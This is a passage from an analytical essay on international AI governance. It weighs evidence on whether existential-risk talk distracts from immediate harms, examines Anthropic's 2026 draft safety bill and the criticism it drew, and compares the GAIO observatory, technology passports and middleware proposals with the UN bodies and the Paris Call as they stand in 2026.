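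The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. All groups in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

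One result went the other way in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines crowd out everyday worries. However, participants read about a danger, whereas the public in Kaspersen and Wallach's account believes that someone is already dealing with it. The experiments also measured opinions after only one brief exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Even if voters can worry about two things at once, legislators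 have limited time for hearings.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little evidence in politics or business that talk of existential risk distracts from other AI harms. California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks. They also argue that talking up extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because worried policymakers tend to regulate more. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A few examples also cannot rule out distraction elsewhere.

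A billionaire who wants to avoid regulation can also attack it directly, as the investor Marc Andreessen did in a 2023 manifesto that presents technology as the answer to every material problem. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare the manifesto with a text from an institute that warns of extinction and one from a group of scholars critical of AI. They argue that all three camps narrow the choices people consider. Those who fear extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists such as Andreessen reject regulation, and some critics treat reform as futile. Kaspersen shares many of the critics' concerns but has not given up on reform.

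If companies did want to keep the public from mobilising, extinction might still be a safer subject for them than jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. Concern rises when the message is about work, relationships or mental health.

### What AI leaders asked for in 2026

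The billionaire Kaspersen and Wallach describe talks about distant danger to keep regulators away. But in 2026, AI companies and their employees talked about catastrophic danger and asked for regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July, 1,134 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and the heads of rival companies backed him.

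On November 30, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. They noted that no new law had followed in the eleven weeks since his September essay.

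David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulated firms shape the rules in their own interest. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. Kaspersen, Wallach and Leins had used the same phrase in June 2023, when they accused companies of "disingenuous calls for regulations".

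But Sacks starts from very different beliefs. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was becoming a panic. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability, which lets injured people sue, to an approval system. Kaspersen objects when companies write the rules, but she wants strong rules.

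The best evidence for her suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress and Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

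Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than a rival bill in Congress. He thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the bill.

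The company also has a commercial interest. Karpf points out that it was preparing to go public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit that slows every company equally can help the one that is ahead.

Other facts fit sincere concern better. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. The company delayed training its next model by six weeks, a modest but real sacrifice in a race. According to VandeHei and Allen, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely, which would hurt their employers.

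The plan Anthropic published in June would also exempt most small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and meet a size test, such as making more than $500 million from AI. Sacks countered that the draft bill would eventually cover much smaller firms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

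The billionaire story does not fit these events well, because Amodei is asking for more regulation and his rivals have backed a slower pace. A weaker version is still defensible, since people can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still write rules that suit them, and a law about catastrophes may do nothing about biased hiring software. It is also easier to check what a law would do than why someone proposed it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) does this for the plans OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model, whereas the government could under Anthropic's.

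### Arendt, leaded petrol and superfluous people

Kaspersen, Wallach and Leins think the harm can occur without bad motives. Their June 2023 essay draws on two of Hannah Arendt's ideas about evil. She coined "the banality of evil" in 1963, in response to the trial of Adolf Eichmann. He struck her as an ordinary man who had helped organise mass murder by following instructions without question. "Radical evil", an idea she took from Immanuel Kant, meant treating human beings, or some kinds of them, as superfluous.

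The three authors fear that AI encourages the first kind because it states falsehoods with confidence and people defer to it. Organisations can also blame it for their decisions, much as businesses sometimes use consultants to justify a decision they know is wrong. The authors see the second kind in the aim of replacing human effort with systems that need no salary or sick leave.

They write that they do not want to trivialise Nazi crimes, that AI developers are not committing evil as Eichmann did, and that AI systems are not like gas chambers. But they still conclude that good people doing their jobs are slowly turning banality into radical evil.

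The first comparison is useful for everyday decisions. A benefits officer who follows software in rejecting a claim, without asking why, shows the thoughtlessness that worried Arendt. The comparison fits AI developers less well. More than a thousand people signed a public letter asking for ways to slow the work, which is the opposite of unquestioning obedience.

The second comparison depends on two meanings of "superfluous". An employer who no longer needs someone's work has not decided that the person has no value, and retired people still have value even though no one employs them. The authors partly concede this when they write that eliminating jobs is "arguably evil" unless people receive the means for a meaningful life in some other way. A decent income would remove much of the harm of losing a job, but no payment could have made the Nazi treatment of Jews acceptable.

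Their comparison with leaded petrol fits AI more closely. Lead stopped engines from knocking, and Thomas Midgley, who invented the fuel, knew about lead poisoning because he had suffered from it. Less harmful solutions existed, but leaded petrol was enormously profitable, and industry developed the alternatives only after legislators changed the incentives. AI companies can likewise keep the revenue from a product while other people bear much of the harm.

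But leaded petrol released the same poison wherever people burned it, and there were other ways to stop the knocking. AI has thousands of uses, some harmful and some, like the Swedish screening, apparently beneficial, so there is no obvious equivalent to banning one ingredient. AI's makers have also publicised its dangers. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to set up an emergency review group.

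## What she says governance must do

Kaspersen wants rules and institutions that cross borders, because AI companies can serve customers from almost anywhere. Leaded petrol was different, since countries could phase it out one at a time. Two documents from 2023 describe the rules and institutions she wants.

The first is the Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), which the Council developed with IEEE after two workshops that June, one hosted by UNESCO in Paris and the other by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, in Geneva. Kaspersen and Wallach took part, but the document has no individual byline. The second is Kaspersen's "middleware" essay, which also appears under her name in the Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), AIEI's submission to the UN technology envoy.

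### A framework in five parts

The Carnegie Council and IEEE propose five components:

1. A neutral technical organisation works out which laws, standards and practices have gained the widest acceptance around the world, and checks again as the technology changes.
2. The Global AI Observatory (GAIO) reports on the AI systems in use, as close to real time as possible, so that governments can respond before serious harm occurs.
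3. A body with "limited enforcement powers" promotes compliance with global standards. UN agencies could develop it together, with support from technical organisations such as IEEE.
4. A toolbox of assessments and certificates shows whether a system meets the standards. The companies that build AI systems, or the tools for assessing them, may not carry out these assessments.
5. Software and hardware tools for auditing, which the document calls "regulation in a box", are free for everyone. Scientists and engineers keep checking and adapting them.

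The first part has a weakness, because wide acceptance is a poor guide to a standard's quality. Governments may accept a standard because it requires little of them. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice.

The third part, enforcement, is the vaguest. Kaspersen and Wallach admit in the Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023) that it may take longer to develop, and ask for GAIO to be set up immediately. They do not say what penalties the enforcement body could impose.

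The free tools also need a funder, and the framework doesn't specify one. It does include a request that companies help provide the tools. If the companies also paid for them, auditors would depend on the firms they audit. Kaspersen has a similar complaint about risk researchers, who she says depend on technology donors.

### GAIO and its registries

Geoff Mulgan of University College London, Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four others made the case for GAIO in a separate paper, which AIEI included in its submission to the UN. The July framework adopts the idea, which did not originate with Kaspersen, and changes some details.

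GAIO would publish an annual report on trends, investment, standards and the choices governments face. It would include scenarios for technologies likely to arrive within two or three years. That is a long time in AI, because at the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can complete would grow about tenfold between annual reports and about a hundredfold in two years.

GAIO would also keep four registries, which it would update continuously:

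- harmful incidents involving AI
- new applications and, where possible, expected ones
- the history of each system, including its tests, its updates and the experience of countries that have used it
- the origins of data, code and models

A health ministry with no staff who can test AI could look up a diagnostic tool before buying it, to see how it had performed in other countries, whether it had harmed anyone, and whether its training data included patients like the ministry's own. The ministry could also use the registry of new applications to spot products of concern before anyone tried to sell them to it.

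Much of this information belongs to companies that would rather keep it private. In her October essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen proposes letting people report incidents anonymously and having technically qualified staff assess their claims. Mulgan, Malone and their co-authors suggest whistleblowing methods modelled on the US government's generous rewards. Kaspersen concedes that some of her proposals might require companies to give up intellectual property, and that national security will affect what states agree to share.

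### A hospital system with a technology passport

The enforcement body could use technology passports, which follow an AI system through its life. Expert reviewers stamp the passport after verifying that the system meets criteria fixed in advance. Kaspersen's essay proposes a stamp when the system takes in new data, connects to another system, gets a new purpose or goes out of service.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank emergency patients by urgency. The developer trained the system on adults, and the hospital now adds records from a children's ward. Reviewers would have to test the system separately on children, since a heart rate that is alarming in an adult can be normal in a baby.

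Next, the hospital connects the system to its bed-booking software. The reviewers might find that when the AI fails to produce a score, the booking software reads the blank as zero and sends the patient to the back of the queue. Testing either program alone would not reveal this fault.

A year later, managers want to use the urgency scores to decide how many nurses to put on each shift. Scores that put patients in the right order may be useless for estimating how much care they need, so the reviewers could refuse to approve the new use even though the software is the same. When the hospital retires the system, the reviewers would check what happens to the patients' data and whether the booking software still depends on its scores.

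A hospital abroad could read this record and avoid repeating most of the work. But Kaspersen does not say who would write the criteria, who would pay the reviewers or what would happen to a hospital that skipped a stamp.

Passports would also be harder to apply to a general chatbot. People can use it for a new purpose whenever they ask for a new kind of help, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Reviewers could review only high-risk uses, such as medical advice, but the developer may not know which users rely on the chatbot for those.

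### Middleware until there is a treaty

In computing, middleware is software that lets separate programs work together. Kaspersen's version would connect existing institutions and rules until states agree on binding ones, ideally in a treaty. She wants to avoid both ambitious plans that fail and proposals that only state admirable goals. Her essay contains 17 proposals, which could be divided among different organisations.

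Several of them repeat GAIO's tasks, but others go further. One is an assembly, similar to a conference of treaty members, that could agree to restrict dangerous uses of AI before an AI treaty exists.

Her "declaration portal" comes from arms control, where states declare the weapons or materials they hold and, under the stronger treaties, inspectors check the declarations. The portal would require states and companies to disclose what AI they are developing and how they use it. But an interim body has no obvious way to require this, and without inspectors it would struggle to spot a false declaration. Voluntary declarations could still build some trust, especially if rivals could compare them with what they already knew.

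Kaspersen draws on three existing institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a shared assessment of the evidence, and the annual report she proposes would do the same for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology while checking that no one diverts it to military use. CERN brings countries together to do basic research in physics, but she develops this model the least. None of the 17 proposals is for a joint laboratory, and the closest is a set of open-source test environments.

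### Companies as advisers

Under the July framework, companies should provide tools, technical advice and suggestions about norms, but should have "no final role" in setting the norms, enforcing them or deciding who gets the tools. This limit is meant to prevent regulatory capture. The framework bars developers from carrying out assessments but not from paying for them, a gap that Anthropic's leaked draft bill also left.

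Three months later, Kaspersen proposed a Technology Alignment Council, where global technology firms would meet quarterly to share what they were learning about governance. She thought it would help prevent undue concentration of power. The council would only consult, so it would not strictly break the July rule.

However, companies can shape a rule even if they don't make the final decision. If regulators learn what is technically feasible mainly from a council of large firms, they may never consider a rule that those firms call impossible. Kaspersen also proposes red teams, groups of outside experts who would probe AI systems for problems. To protect them from such influence, she would renew their membership every two years and make members declare any involvement in AI development. She describes no such safeguards for the council, which could at least publish its minutes and include people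 from outside the industry.

The framework also names IEEE, Kaspersen's current employer, as a supporter of the enforcement body. Her essay recommends running certification programmes with "credible professional technical organizations", a description that fits IEEE. If IEEE also became the neutral organisation in the first part of the framework, it would judge its own standards against its competitors'. Kaspersen was alert to such conflicts of interest and proposed a repository of standards that would check for them, but she does not say how the repository should treat IEEE.

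The framework also contains no tax or competition measures. In their January 2023 essay for the Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Wallach asked what kind of tax would discourage employers from replacing workers, and how to redistribute goods and services to people who lose their jobs. The framework could make AI safer without changing who owns it or who profits from it. Mulgan and Malone's version of GAIO would at least study AI's effects on labour markets and measure the economic value it creates.

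### One body or many

Roberts, Hine and their co-authors responded to the many proposals for new AI institutions, not specifically to GAIO. They see two barriers. The first is that states regard AI as a source of military and economic advantage and do not trust one another to keep agreements. At the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that US export controls were undermining cooperation. The second is that existing international institutions are slow and overlap, and new ones could make this worse. For example, IEEE and three other bodies already set AI standards, so companies can choose the one they like best.

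Roberts and colleagues also doubt that nuclear oversight is a good model, because AI has many more uses than nuclear material and does not face the same physical bottlenecks. The bottleneck argument is weaker for the most advanced models, which need large numbers of specialised chips. The United States relies on that bottleneck when it restricts chip exports to slow China's AI development.

Roberts and colleagues add that the IAEA began in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. This history also gives some support to Kaspersen, who hopes middleware will likewise start weak and gain stronger powers later. But Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA benefited from a consensus that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence, and in 2024 they saw no such consensus about AI.

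Roberts and colleagues would rather improve coordination between existing institutions, with the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, providing expert guidance for now. The July framework rejects the OECD's existing AI observatory as a substitute for GAIO because it does not represent all countries and has no oversight role. Roberts and colleagues accept that some states may ignore the OECD because of its limited membership. They suggest that the G20, which includes China and India, could give the OECD specific tasks.

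Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick reach a similar conclusion in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A regime complex is a group of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Klein and Patrick argue that health, aviation and military uses of AI need different rules, and that a small group of countries can often act faster than the whole world. They admit that a regime complex can leave gaps, duplicate work and let countries choose whichever forum suits them.

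Kaspersen is closer to this position than the word "observatory" suggests. The functions she proposes can be spread across several organisations, and the framework would house GAIO in an existing organisation. Klein and Patrick, for their part, want a scientific body to keep a registry of advanced civilian AI research. They and Kaspersen still disagree, mainly about how much authority anyone should have to make the institutions work together. Kaspersen wants more because she hopes for eventual binding rules.

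Kate Jones of the think tank Chatham House starts instead from existing human rights law. Her Carnegie Council article, *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023), responds to the January essay and came out five months before the framework. Jones argues that governments need not invent new principles, because human rights law is already widely accepted and courts have been applying it to questions such as fairness for decades. It also has a method for settling conflicts. Police use of facial recognition, for example, must have a legal basis, be necessary for a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be proportionate to that aim.

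This would help fill a gap in the passport scheme, which depends on criteria that Kaspersen does not supply. Reviewers of the hospital system could ask whether it needed each piece of patient data. The framework mentions rights and would involve the UN's human rights office, but rights are not its starting point. Jones's approach would not remove the political disagreement. Roberts and colleagues describe how the EU and China both endorsed fairness in AI, but the EU moved against facial recognition while China allowed systems that identify people's ethnicity.

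The July document ends with the admission that it raises "countless questions", including who would settle disputes and how the institutions would stay neutral. In October, Kaspersen asked whether the International Court of Justice could help or AI needed a separate court. The existing court decides cases only between states, so a patient could not use it to sue a foreign AI company.

### What exists in December 2026

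In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that do part of what GAIO would do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, gives every country a place to discuss how to govern AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

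| GAIO's task | Who does it now | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | The UN scientific panel | Can inform governments but not direct them |
| Global debate | The UN Global Dialogue | Discussion only |
| Registry of incidents | The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and an OECD monitor, both relying heavily on news reports | Cannot make companies report |
| Registry of new applications | No global body; EU law provides for a database of high-risk systems | Covers only the EU market |
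| System histories | Companies and national testing institutes, separately | No common format and few duties to publish |
| Origins of data, code and models | No global body; EU law requires summaries of the training data for general-purpose models | Covers only the EU market |

Governments have made the most progress on the tasks that require the least from companies. The registries depend on information from companies, and only parts of them exist. The strongest powers are regional. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the EU can fine companies that break the law.

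The panel has already done some work of the kind Kaspersen wanted for countries with few resources. In November, it reported that AI models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, and it encouraged countries to test models in their own languages.

The Paris Call, an agreement from November 9, 2026, nominally covers more of GAIO's work. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. It also promises warning systems for serious incidents. But developers need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

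In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the agreement as too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but French President Emmanuel Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

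The Paris Call also gives companies a different role from the one Kaspersen wanted. They signed it alongside governments and share responsibility for building the common framework, though national authorities would oversee their compliance with safety standards. The United States gives companies even more freedom under an agreement that President Trump and a group of executives produced in September, which relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

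At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres called for something stronger, a global framework on AI risk with common testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight. He asked countries to finish it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

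Much of this resembles the July 2023 framework, but many people had proposed similar measures, and nothing in Guterres's remarks indicates that he took them from Kaspersen. He also cited warnings from leading AI developers as a reason to act. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to negotiate.

The summit also addressed inequality more directly than the framework does. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their own expertise. These measures would narrow the gap between countries but would do little for workers whose employers replace them with software.

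Two leaders at the summit suggested ways to enforce rules without waiting for a treaty. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to enter markets. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted AI models to be sold only if buyers had the right to cut them off in an emergency. Similarly, countries are already expected to close their airspace to airlines that violate international aviation rules. An AI company could afford to lose Barbados as a customer, so the threat would work only if many countries, or a few large ones, made it together.
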